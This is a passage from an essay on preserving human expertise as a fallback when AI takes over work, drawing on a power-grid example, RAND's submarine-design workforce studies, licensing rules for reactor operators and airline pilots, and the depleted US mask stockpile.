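The company then repeats the test with the AI switched on. If the engineers catch 91 percent of the faults with the same rate of false alarms, the square of their d' is about 8.96, and the AI has added 6.25. The company should also score the AI alone on the same plans. In Gan and Gan's model it should also get 6.25, which means catching about 80 percent of the faults. If it scores higher than that, the engineers are not getting the full benefit of its advice. They may be deferring to it instead of using their own judgement, or they and the AI may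 be relying on the same evidence. Part of the difference can also come from the AI reporting only a pass or a fail and not how sure it is.

Scoring the AI alone also helps the company detect the silent degradation that Shelby describes, in which an AI begins to fail without anybody noticing. If the company repeats the test on new plans from current work and the AI's score falls, this degradation has begun.

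To estimate the survival rate, the company tests the same engineers again after a year or more and records how much practice and training each one had in between. It can then separate what they kept from what they relearned. If tests two years apart show that 81 percent of the capability survived, that works out to a yearly rate of 90 percent. An engineer who scored unusually well the first time through luck will probably do worse the second time, and the drop looks like lost skill. Gan and Gan's remedy is to score two halves of each test separately and use one to correct for chance in the other.

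The practice records have to show what people did. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later government auditors found that the regulator was not well placed to determine how often pilots did so. The lead time comes from training records. Gan and Gan suggest using the time trainees take to become fully competent, which is a cautious estimate because some will be useful earlier.

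### How precise the tests are

A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound plans is not very precise. For the engineers who caught half of the faults, the square of d' has a standard error of about 0.8, so a measured value of 2.71 is compatible with anything from about 1.1 to 4.3. From this the company can conclude that its engineers fall far short of a 90 percent target, but not whether they have got slightly worse since last year. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the engineers lose 0.37 in one period without practice, which is less than half the standard error.

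The easiest way to make the test more precise is to add sound plans, because they account for most of the uncertainty at a low false-alarm rate and adding them doesn't require inventing more faults. Using 400 sound plans instead of 100 cuts the standard error of d' from 0.25 to 0.16. To detect a loss of 0.37 reliably, the company would need nearly 4,000 plans of each kind in each of the two tests, which forty engineers can provide if each reviews 100 of each kind. A yearly test can therefore detect a loss of skill in the cadre as a whole, but not in individual engineers.

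Gan and Gan's model also leaves out several things that matter in a control room. It measures whether engineers find a fault but not how long they take, and finding a fault an hour after the switching is of little use. It does not cover how well a team works together or whether its members have been following the state of the grid. It assumes that faults are equally common before and during the interruption, which affects a company's estimate of total harm but not the required detection rate. It also assumes that nobody is deliberately choosing the faults, but an attacker could pick a kind that the tests never included or send more plans than the engineers could read.

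### Keeping a team or rebuilding one

Gan and Gan's calculation suits work that cannot wait. For less urgent work, such as designing a replacement for the grid's AI, the company could instead let its designers go and accept a delay while it rebuilds the team. Whether that saves money depends on how hard it is to rebuild the team.

In 2005 the US Navy had nearly finished designing its Virginia class of submarines. For the first time since it began building nuclear submarines, it had no new class to design, so it asked RAND how many of its designers and engineers it should pay to keep.

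RAND simulated the workforce at the two shipyards that could do the job, Electric Boat and Newport News. In the simulation, some people retire or leave each year, new hires are less productive at first, and a yard can absorb only a limited number at once. RAND assumed that the next design would begin in 2014, last 15 years and take about 35 million hours of work. It compared reserves of different sizes with letting each yard shrink to fit the work it already had.

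| If one yard did the whole design | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest number of people to keep | 800 | 1,050 |
| Delay after doing nothing | About 3 years | About 7 years |
| Cost of keeping people until the design starts | $600 million | $900 million |
| Total cost, including the design, after keeping them | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Cost of the design after doing nothing | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |

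Keeping the number of people that minimized costs would have saved about 10 percent at Electric Boat and 36 percent at Newport News. Newport News would have saved more partly because it would soon finish designing an aircraft carrier and would then have had fewer people to rebuild from. But keeping more than about 1,400 people at Electric Boat would have cost more than doing nothing.

These savings are uncertain. The shipyards that would have received the money supplied the figures for hiring, departures and productivity, although RAND checked them against those of other yards. RAND also assumed, based on only four earlier programmes, that every 1 percent of delay adds 1 percent to the cost of the design. The cheapest number to keep rose to 1,000 at Electric Boat and 1,300 at Newport News under less favourable assumptions about the workforce, and fell to 650 and 750 under more favourable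 ones. RAND advises readers to compare the options with each other and not to treat the totals as budget estimates.

RAND also gives a simpler example that shows what causes the delays. A design team needs 100 people at its peak. New people start at half the productivity of experienced ones and take eight years to catch up. Each year, the team can hire at most a quarter of its current number.

| People kept before the design starts | Extra cost of the design | Extra time |
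|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 percent | 70 percent |
| 25 | 15 percent | 20 percent |
| 50 | 9 percent | None |
| 75 | 4 percent | None |

RAND compares each case with keeping all 100 and measures time in whole years, so it could have missed a short delay in the lower two rows. The limit on hiring causes most of the delay. New people need experienced ones to teach them, so a small team can only grow slowly. If a team grows by a quarter each year and nobody leaves, it takes about ten years to get from 10 people to 100, and about three years to get there from 50.

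This exposes a weakness in using a fixed lead time, as Gan and Gan do. If the AI has gone for good and the grid company needs 400 engineers, the last may not start training until long after the first have finished, because there are not enough teachers. If the company started with 40 engineers and the cadre grew by a quarter each year, reaching 400 would take about ten years. A planner who expects to expand the cadre should therefore also work out how many teachers that requires, and set the cadre's size to whichever number is larger.

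The company also has to work out how many people it needs for each skill separately. RAND divides submarine design into 16 groups of skills and notes that about a tenth of the technical skills require ten years of on-the-job experience. Some skills, such as making a submarine quiet, hardly exist outside the industry. A yard that kept 800 people but lost its few acoustics specialists would still have to wait for new ones.

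RAND's first recommendation was to avoid the gap. If the Navy started the next design in 2009 and spread it over 20 years, the designers would have real work. The cost of keeping idle people would fall to $50 million at Electric Boat and $15 million at Newport News, and the total cost would fall to $2.9 billion at either yard. RAND warned that a slower design would add five years of overheads and might be out of date when the first submarine went to sea. But it doubted that any substitute work would maintain the designers' skills as well as designing a new class of submarine would.

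### What happened to Britain's Astute submarines

Britain went through such a gap. RAND's *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base* (2005) counted eight to ten years between the first submarines of successive earlier classes, but expected 16 years between the first of the Vanguard class and the first of the Astute class.

RAND describes the consequences in *Learning from Experience* (2011). Employment at the Barrow shipyard, which builds Britain's nuclear submarines, fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Most of those who left were craftsmen, but many designers and engineers went too. The yard built surface ships, which kept some people employed but gave them little practice at the hardest parts of submarine work. Many suppliers also left the industry, so parts the designers had planned to reuse were no longer available.

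The Ministry of Defence was losing its own experts at the same time. It had decided to hand responsibility for the design to a private contractor and cut its staff at the shipyard from 50 to four. GEC Marconi, which won the contract in 1997, had never designed a submarine. It became clear only in August 2002 that the programme was more than three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget. By 2009 the first submarine was 57 months late, and the estimated cost of the contract had risen by £1.35 billion, or 53 percent.

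The gap was only one cause of this. The shipyard changed owners three times in less than five years, and the contractor's design team worked far away from the yard. The design software created extra work, although the ministry had expected it to save work. The contract also paid the yard for installing pipes and cables, so the yard installed some before the design was finished and later had to rip them out. In 2005 RAND thought it would be difficult to separate the effect of the gap from that of the other problems, and its later account gives no figure for the gap's effect either.

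RAND estimated in 2005 that Britain could maintain its ability to design submarines with a core of about 200 people, at a cost of perhaps £15 million a year. Some specialities would need only a few people, while marine engineering and systems engineering would need about two dozen each. Over 16 years, such a core would have cost £240 million, ignoring inflation. That is roughly 18 percent of the Astute overrun, so the core would have paid for itself if it had prevented that share of the extra cost. This seems plausible, but 200 designers could not have replaced the lost craftsmen and suppliers, or the ministry's own inspectors.

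Britain eventually borrowed the expertise in 2003, when the ministry arranged for about 100 designers and managers from Electric Boat to help. About a dozen worked in Barrow, and the rest worked in the United States and sent drawings over a secure link. The Electric Boat staff set up the design software and taught the yard newer ways of building, and one of them eventually took charge of the whole project at Barrow.

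Electric Boat had these people because the United States had kept designing submarines while Britain had stopped. RAND pointed out in 2005 that two countries can help each other through a gap only if their gaps come at different times. A grid company that plans to borrow engineers from abroad should check whether AI has taken over the same work there.

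## Keeping experts competent when AI does the work

Suppose the grid company has hired its 55 engineers and all have passed the test. The AI still does the work, so an engineer may go months without checking a switching plan, and the 90 percent survival rate the company planned on may be too high. The company has to create the practice that the job no longer provides. There are five main ways to do this.

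| Method | What it keeps in practice | Main cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserving a share of real work | Routine checking, and familiarity with the present grid | Slower work on that share | Rare faults and emergencies |
| Rotation through a post without AI | Hands-on operation and tacit knowledge | Running that post less efficiently | Parts of the grid that only the AI runs |
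| Simulators | Rare and dangerous events | Building the simulator and updating it with every change to the grid | Anything its designers did not know |
| Drills with the AI switched off | Teamwork, equipment and lines of authority | Lost efficiency and some risk to customers | Regular practice for each person |
| Independent design exercises | The ability to design a replacement | Salaries for designs that nobody may build | Feedback from real use |

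### What each method can do

The company could reserve a share of real work for its 55 engineers by having them check a tenth of the 1,000 weekly plans before they see the checking AI's verdict. At an hour a plan, this takes 100 hours a week, or less than two hours per engineer. The engineers find out at once whether their verdict matches the AI's, and the AI can still catch faults they miss. But if one plan in 100 is faulty, each engineer will see a real fault only about once a year, so the company has to plant some too.

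Reserving real work for experts can also become harder as a system comes to depend on automation. Aviation authorities halved the required vertical distance between aircraft above 29,000 feet to 1,000 feet, and airlines have since had to use the autopilot there to keep aircraft apart. An AI that runs power lines close to their limits could similarly leave engineers few chances to practise.

With rotation, engineers take turns in a post where people still do the work by hand and spend the rest of their time in other jobs. This is the best method for newcomers, who can learn alongside somebody experienced. Airbus applied a similar idea to simulator training for its A350 airliner, in which pilots fly the first session by hand and are introduced to the automation later.

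Simulators let people practise emergencies that nobody would cause on purpose. The best evidence for them comes from medicine. In a 2011 meta-analysis of 14 studies, William McGaghie and colleagues found that simulation combined with deliberate practice produced better results than traditional clinical education. In deliberate practice, learners repeat a defined skill and get feedback until they reach a set standard. However, the studies covered specific clinical skills and mostly involved people still in training, so they do not show that a simulator can preserve a veteran's judgement for 20 years. Gan and Gan, who cite the meta-analysis, add that an organisation must assess task by task whether its exercises reproduce the range of cases people meet in routine work, which the number of course hours does not show.

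Simulator sessions can also become too predictable. In a 2013 NASA study, pilots faced abnormal events both in the scripted form common in airline training and in a less predictable form. The researchers concluded that the responses pilots learn in training may not carry over to real flights, and they advised switching off the automation in training so that pilots learn to recognise trouble without its alerts. If a grid simulator relies on the AI's own model of the grid, engineers will learn the AI's mistakes and may lose the simulator in the same interruption that stops the AI.

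Drills with the AI switched off are the only method that tests the whole organisation, including whether the radios work and whether the duty engineer dares to disconnect the AI. But they give each engineer little practice. A 24-hour drill covers three shifts of eight engineers, so it involves 24 of the 55. With one drill a year, each engineer takes part about once every 27 months.

In an independent design exercise, a small team designs a replacement for the grid's control system without the AI's help, and other engineers look for flaws in the design. Nuclear weapons laboratories have used such exercises. At RAND's figure of $200,000 a person-year, a team of ten would cost $2 million a year. Given RAND's doubts about substitute work, the company should build at least a small part of each design and run it in one substation.

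### The rules for reactor operators

American nuclear power plants combine several of these methods. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses*, a reactor operator keeps active status by doing the job on at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short can return only after the plant certifies that their qualifications are current and that they have completed at least 40 hours of shift work under the direction of a licensed operator. Those hours must include a full tour of the plant and all required shift-handover procedures.

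Operators also requalify continuously, in cycles of no more than two years. They take a written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year. The standard programme lists 27 manoeuvres and malfunctions, and operators only practise those that apply to their plant's design. Of the 27, they must practise 12 every year, including a shutdown, a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power. They practise the other 15 every two years, including the failure of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. A plant may propose a different programme if it is based on a systematic analysis of the operators' job.

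Operators can practise in a simulator if it behaves like their plant and has a similar control layout. They can also rehearse emergencies at the plant's real control panel by discussing each step without touching the controls. A grid company could run this second kind of rehearsal cheaply, since it needs no simulator, and without putting customers at risk.

The shift requirement comes to 56 or 60 hours a quarter, a little over a tenth of a full-time job, so one post can keep many people in practice. A post staffed around the clock has about 273 eight-hour shifts a quarter, enough for 39 people to work seven each. The grid company could therefore keep all 55 engineers at the reactor operators' level of practice with two posts run by hand, perhaps in a single district, and the engineers could spend most of their time on other work. Seven shifts may be too many or too few for grid work, and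 the company should adjust the number based on the results of its yearly tests.

### The rules for airline pilots

Airline pilots have a much lower practice minimum of three takeoffs and landings in 90 days. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* lets pilots do all of them in an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the deadline has to make three more under the supervision of a check pilot. These must include a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine, a landing from an instrument approach to the lowest limits the airline may use, and a landing to a full stop.

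According to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, relief pilots on international flights routinely go to the simulator to become current again. Many domestic pilots did the same during the pandemic. Simulators let airlines keep pilots qualified when there is not enough flying for everyone, and an expert cadre would always have too little hands-on work to go around.

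The airline rule does not specify how much of each approach the pilot must fly by hand. But the rule for charter flights, *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications* in the Code of Federal Regulations, counts a takeoff or landing only if the pilot was the "sole manipulator of the flight controls". Neither rule covers navigating without the flight computer, the task that the Boeing 747 pilots in the NASA simulator found hardest. If a grid company copied the airline rule, its crews might stay good at closing breakers while its engineers forgot how to check a schedule.

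### When nobody records the practice

In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to allow more flying by hand, but it had no method for determining how often pilots did it, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure.

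The auditors visited nine airlines. Only two analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged flying by hand in normal conditions. One of the airlines that discouraged hand flying allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, but its senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them.

Simulator training did not reliably make up for this. None of the initial simulator programmes the auditors reviewed specified how long pilots had to fly by hand. One pilot who did evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" in a graded test, to reduce the chance of a mistake. Experts taking a test have the same reason to use AI, so an examiner who wants to know what they can do without it has to switch it off.

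An organisation also cannot rely on its experts' self-reports. The auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, in which 80 percent said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. On a five-point scale where 4 met the FAA's standard, the group's average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for takeoffs.

The FAA answered that a new training rule would require pilots to practise several manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including arrivals, departures and flying with unreliable airspeed readings. The auditors replied that the FAA had not shown how it knew this would be enough. FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) went further and advised airlines to identify suitable opportunities for flying by hand on normal flights, but this advice is not binding and sets no minimum.

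A grid company can count practice more easily than an airline regulator can, because its own software can log who made each decision and whether the AI's answer was on the screen at the time. It should set the minimum amount of practice as a number of unaided decisions rather than hours, because an engineer who spends an eight-hour shift approving the AI's plans practises only approving them.

### The US Navy and celestial navigation

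The US Navy stopped training officers in celestial navigation in 2006. This method finds a ship's position by using a sextant to measure the angles of the Sun or stars above the horizon. Satellite navigation is easier and far more accurate, but the Navy resumed teaching the old method to ships' navigators in 2011, and the Naval Academy put it back into its courses in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellite system.

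The Navy resumed teaching celestial navigation easily because it had not stopped for long. Many serving officers had learned the method, merchant officers still had to learn it, and anyone could buy a sextant and the yearly tables. The Academy's new lessons took only about three hours, enough to explain the method but not to make someone quick and reliable at it on a moving deck.

The Navy also chose a skill that stays useful. The stars move as predictably as they did in 1990, and an error of a mile or two does little harm in mid-ocean, so an officer who learned celestial navigation before satellites took over could still use it today. Skill at running a grid may not last as well, because the AI could have rearranged the grid in the ten years since an engineer learned to run it.

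### When the system outgrows its experts

The hardest objection to a standing cadre is that its members will practise the wrong thing. If they practise running the grid as it was when people last ran it, they preserve knowledge of a system that no longer exists. They could instead try to follow what the AI does now, but that may be beyond any expert's understanding.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates that the time horizon of AI models on mainly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

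At that pace, the time horizon grows about tenfold a year. During the four years in which the grid company trains an engineer, it would double 13 times and pass a century of skilled work. This only extrapolates the trend, which may break long before then. But even at half the pace, the time horizon would grow a hundredfold in four years, to more than a year of skilled work, so an engineer who starts a course on today's AI would face a very different AI by the end of it.

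Errors in METR's measurements would do little to weaken this argument. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at 3.6 months per doubling, that would move any date on the trend by about four months.

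There are better reasons for doubt. METR's tasks differ from grid control, and a task that takes a person a month may consist of steps that any expert can follow. Progress has also been slower where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a test for a grid's AI takes similar judgement, so engineers may still be able to design good tests when they can no longer match the AI's schedules. But this advantage may not last the length of a four-year training course.

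### Practising a simpler substitute

The company can avoid the race by training its engineers to run the grid with the fixed schedule and manual switching described earlier, rather than the way the AI runs it. This simpler method would be a backup, like celestial navigation on a ship.

The engineers still need to keep up with the equipment. A reactor operator's licence covers only one plant, and requalification has to include changes to that plant's design and procedures. The grid company would likewise have to teach its engineers about every new line and substation, and rewrite the manual schedule whenever an addition made it unworkable.

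The simpler system will also cover a shrinking share of demand if the grid grows and nobody expands the manual equipment. Suppose manual operation can meet 80 percent of demand today. If demand grows by 7 percent a year, it can meet only about 41 percent after ten years, even if the crews are as good as ever. Eventually it will fall below the minimum service the company promised to hospitals and homes, and further training cannot fix that.

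Practice on the substitute also does not prepare engineers to check the AI while it is working, so the company has to train some of them separately for that.

### Letting the AI teach

If an AI understands the grid better than any person does, it may be the best available teacher. Catalini and colleagues expect AI-generated practice to help people master skills faster. An AI could invent a thousand storms, let an engineer respond to each, and explain what it would have done. The trials in mathematics and sympathetic conversation give this idea some support, since people learned well when they did the work themselves and the AI gave hints or comments.

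In those trials, however, the researchers were teaching skills that people already had, and they knew what a good answer looked like. No human examiner can judge whether an engineer has learned a method that only the AI knows. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because the systems share blind spots. An AI that teaches a class and then marks its exams has the same problem. If it wrongly teaches that a line can carry more power in cold weather than it can, every engineer in the class will believe it.

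The company can get round part of this problem by testing the engineers' predictions. With the AI switched off, the engineers look at 100 new situations and write down what they think the AI will do and how hot each line will get. Their answers show whether they understand the AI and whether they understand the grid. The company can check the temperature predictions with thermometers, which don't depend on the AI. If a year of lessons does not improve the engineers' predictions, the AI is either a poor teacher or too hard for them to understand, and the company should put the money into the simpler substitute.

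If people later discover a serious fault in the AI, they will have to re-examine what it taught them. There also seems to be no evidence yet that an AI teacher can shorten years of professional training enough for experts to keep up with a system that changes every few months.

### Turning AI results into human understanding

A cadre could also have the standing task of working out what AI has discovered and explaining it to others. Its members would not have to be as capable as the AI, because following a result is usually easier than finding it.

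Theoretical computer scientists have begun to do this. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the square of the list's length. Researchers had long assumed that no method could do substantially better, and they used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too. In 2026 an internal Anthropic model disproved it, along with a similar assumption about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who work on such problems, simplified and strengthened the proof and published it that October in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*.

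The new method lowers the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992. On a list of a million numbers, this saves about 1 percent of the steps, ignoring overheads, so it has little practical use as a faster program. The result matters for what people can learn from it, such as why the old barrier was not real and which other conclusions have lost their support. A simpler proof makes these things easier to learn.

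The example shows that experts can understand and improve something that an AI found first. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a proof doesn't change and contains everything a reader needs to check it. The decisions of an AI that runs a power grid come without proofs, and the AI may soon decide differently. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also had years of experience with such problems, and a field that stopped training people like them would lose the people who can explain what an AI has found.

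Every paper submitted to STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which at least one author, visible on screen, presents the work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the rule responds to papers that make progress on important questions although their authors do not understand the question or the field. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

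Checking for understanding in this way does not take very much time. The public list of submissions to STOC contains 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. If every video lasts 25 minutes, watching each one once would take about 694 hours in total, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members.

It is also a rather weak check, because an author can rehearse a talk that an AI wrote, and nobody can question a recording. An examiner would learn more by removing one of the theorem's assumptions and asking the author which step of the proof now fails. The organisers describe the new policies as experiments, and there are no results yet because decisions are due in February 2027.

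A grid company could set its engineers a similar task. Each month they choose an AI decision that none of them had predicted. They experiment on a copy of the model until they can state a rule in ordinary language, then use the rule to predict the next month's decisions. If the predictions are accurate, a colleague who took no part in the research must explain the rule to the others and answer their questions. The company can then add the rule to the training course and, where people can apply it by hand, to the manual schedule. Because this is real work on the current system, it keeps the engineers' knowledge up to date.

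The engineers will not be able to explain every change. If the supplier makes 20 a week and they can explain two, they will be 936 behind after a year. They should start with the changes that could cut off a hospital or destroy equipment that takes years to replace.

When nobody can explain a dangerous change, the company must either forbid it or rely on the fallback. If the company forbids the change, it loses some efficiency every day, but its engineers can still check that part of the grid. If it allows the change, it should first make sure that the crews can still run the affected district by hand.

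## Who pays, and why reserves are run down

The grid company's 55 engineers and their trainees cost about $16 million a year, and in most years the AI works and nobody needs them. Rohde points out that labour is one of the most visible costs on a balance sheet. A manager who stops hiring trainees can therefore show the saving within months, but the lost ability does not appear in the accounts.

Singh and colleagues cite a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of the business leaders had already noticed deskilling, and more than 60 percent expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. A company can understand the problem and still have good reasons of its own to let its knowledge reserve shrink.

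### Better AI makes a reserve look less worthwhile

Gan and Gan simulate an organisation that weighs the cost of keeping its people in practice against the harm from errors they would miss without it. The organisation bears all of that harm itself and foresees how much skill its people will lose. Its checking AI is unavailable about a fifth of the time. The table compares three versions of the AI, each after a long period in which it was working.

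| Checking AI | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while the AI works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | All | 86.8 percent | 75.0 percent | 77.8 percent |
| Intermediate | 31 percent | 91.1 percent | 50.0 percent | 74.6 percent |
| Best | None | 99.3 percent | 21.5 percent | 71.5 percent |

Human skill prevents some errors even while the AI works, but a better AI leaves fewer for people to catch. The weakest AI and its users together miss 13.2 percent of errors, so more practice still visibly helps while the AI is working. With the best AI, they miss only 0.7 percent. Practice costs as much as before but prevents almost no errors until the AI fails, so the organisation gives it up. Its people then catch 21.5 percent of errors, compared with about 13 percent for people with no training for the task.

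By its own standards, the organisation chose well in using the best AI, because over working and interrupted periods together it misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent with the weakest AI. During interruptions alone, it misses more errors with the best AI (41.3 percent) than with the weakest (23.0 percent). Just after the best AI fails, 78.5 percent of errors get through, so an attacker who could choose the moment would strike then.

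These results depend on the chosen settings, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size in a real company. Gan and Gan accept that some tools make expert judgement more valuable, and better versions of those tools need not weaken the reserve. The recovery in the last column is probably faster than a power grid could achieve, because new training in this simulation starts to help after one period, while the grid company needs four years and enough teachers.

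### Others bear most of the damage

A blackout hurts hospitals, shops and households more than it hurts the company that caused it. When the organisation in Gan and Gan uses the intermediate AI and bears only 30 percent of the harm, it keeps a capability of 0.57, compared with 2.46 when it bears all the harm. Its people then catch 23 percent of errors when the AI fails, instead of 50 percent.

An organisation does not invest in skill at all if it bears less than 6.1 percent of the harm from interruptions that come and go at random. The threshold falls to 3.4 percent if interruptions tend to last, because people who train during a long one are ready in time to be useful. Suppose a blackout costs a region $1 billion, of which the grid company loses $50 million in sales and compensation. At 5 percent of the harm, the company would train nobody if it expected random interruptions and a few people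 if it expected long ones.

### Trained people can leave

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker argued that competitive employers will not pay for general training, which is equally useful to any employer. Trained workers can demand higher wages or take their skills to a rival, so the employer never recovers the cost. Workers therefore pay for the training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn.

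A young engineer may accept low pay to learn a skill that will earn more later, but few employers will pay extra for a skill they use only when the AI fails, so this arrangement is unlikely to fill a reserve. But some of what a cadre knows is useful to only one employer, such as the quirks of a particular substation. Becker expected employers and workers to share the cost of that kind of training.

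Singh and colleagues start from Becker's argument and add AI. In their model, a firm decides how much work to route through people who are less productive than its AI. Involving them lowers output today but builds their skill. If they cannot change jobs, the firm's only reason to involve them is to have a fallback for when the AI fails.

A firm in this position invests less as its AI becomes more reliable. But workers must be more involved to keep their skills when the AI rarely fails, because they practise working alone when it fails. At the learning and forgetting rates in Singh and colleagues' examples, if the AI fails 40 percent of the time, a worker must stay involved in 60 percent of the work to avoid losing skill. If it fails 10 percent of the time, the worker must stay involved in 86 percent.

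The firm also invests most in its least skilled workers, because they are the cheapest to bring up to a usable standard. It lets the skills of its best workers decline. A grid company that followed this rule might end up with plenty of people who can close a breaker but hardly anyone who can find the fault in a switching plan.

The results change if workers can move between two firms that pay the same wages. Each firm then has a reason to offer work that builds skill, mainly to highly skilled workers, because they gain the most from it. If workers care little about building skill when they choose a job, both firms invest less in it than a firm whose workers cannot leave, much as Becker would expect. If workers care a lot, the two firms may invest more than that firm. Even if the two firms are identical, one may train people and the other hire them afterwards.

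All of this assumes that employers pay more for people who can work without AI. If AI does the work at every company, that extra pay could disappear, and engineers would have less reason to choose an employer that keeps them in practice.

### Voters reward relief more than preparation

A government answers for the damage to the whole region, so it has a better reason to pay than the grid company does. But its leaders also have to win elections. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with presidential votes in 3,141 American counties between 1988 and 2004. When relief payments in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparation, such as flood protection and earthquake planning, had no detectable effect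 on votes, even for projects that a president started and finished within one term.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that an extra 1 percent of spending on disaster preparation, or $6.7 million, prevented $49.4 million of damage in one four-year election cycle. That is $7.37 for each dollar spent, or about $15 once they include the benefits in later years. The first-cycle estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar. Even so, the government spent 28 cents on preparation for every dollar of relief in the three years before the 1988 election, and only 5 cents before the 2004 election.

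One possible explanation Healy and Malhotra mention is that voters cannot see the damage that preparation prevented. An expert cadre has the same problem. If it does its job, the public remembers a short power cut, and nobody can prove that the outage would otherwise have lasted a week.

The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports research suggesting that voters are more interested in preparation than politicians assume. Both findings may be right, since people can want their government to prepare without choosing a president on that basis. A politician who campaigned on preparation might do better than the older data suggest.

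### Respirator masks after the 2009 pandemic

The United States keeps medicines and medical equipment for emergencies in its Strategic National Stockpile. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, officials distributed 85 million N95 respirators (fitted masks that block most airborne particles) from the stockpile, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. Congress had paid for the equipment with emergency funds in 2007 and 2009.

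According to the Washington Examiner's *Federal stockpile of N95 masks was depleted under Obama and never restocked*, a federally backed task force and a safety equipment organisation both recommended replacing the masks, which they put at about 100 million. The president of the manufacturers' trade association said that nobody followed this advice. The association's members sell masks, but events in 2020 supported this claim. Between 11 and 24 March, as COVID-19 spread, officials shipped 90 percent of the stockpile's relevant supplies, including about 12 million N95 masks, a seventh of the number distributed in 2009.

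These figures come from *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS). The auditors found that the stockpile's budget fell overall between 2010 and 2017 while Congress and the department kept giving it more to do. Until 2018 the stockpile belonged to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and its managers could not request more money without taking it from other CDC programmes. They had to pay for buildings, staff and security first, and each new drug the government developed for the stockpile added to the cost of storage and replacement.

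With what was left, the managers gave priority to products that nobody could buy quickly in an emergency. The health department spent nearly $5 billion on the stockpile from 2015 to 2021, excluding COVID-19 funds, mostly on anthrax and smallpox, according to HSToday's *HHS Should Address Strategic National Stockpile Requirements and Inventory Risks*. Giving priority to these products was reasonable for a local disaster, when a hospital can order masks but not smallpox vaccine. In the pandemic, every hospital ordered masks at once. Most had kept few in store to save money, and some ended up buying protective equipment from paint shops and beauty salons.

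A tight budget was only part of the problem. The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020) puts the stockpile's budget at about $600 million a year. If masks had cost a dollar each, replacing all 85 million would have taken about 14 percent of one year's budget, though the managers would have had to buy them again whenever they expired.

There was also a reasonable argument against restocking. Relias Media's *As H1N1 pandemic flu stockpiles expire, hospitals turn to reusables* quotes a federal laboratory director who called the number of disposable masks needed in a pandemic "astronomical" and favoured reusable ones. The Veterans Administration bought 180,000 reusable masks. A full restock in 2010 would probably have eased the first weeks of COVID-19 but not ended the shortage.

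The group of experts from several agencies that reviewed the stockpile every year did not meet from 2018 to 2020 because the department was reorganising, and its last review described the stock as of 2016. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) also describes this suspension. In August 2019 a large government exercise showed that the country would struggle to restock masks because it depended on foreign manufacturers. The department circulated the findings in January 2020, the month the United States reported its first COVID-19 cases.

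Emergency funding had filled the stockpile, but there was no regular budget to replenish it. A grid company that trains a cadre with a one-off grant after a bad blackout can expect the cadre to shrink for the same reason.

### The LORAN-C navigation system

LORAN-C was a network of land-based radio stations that the US Coast Guard ran so that ships could find their position. By 2009 most users had switched to GPS. In 2008 the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Coast Guard, endorsed LORAN-C as a backup for GPS, according to Nextgov's *Obama proposes terminating system that backs up GPS* (2009). The department then removed LORAN-C's funding from its next budget and called the system antiquated.

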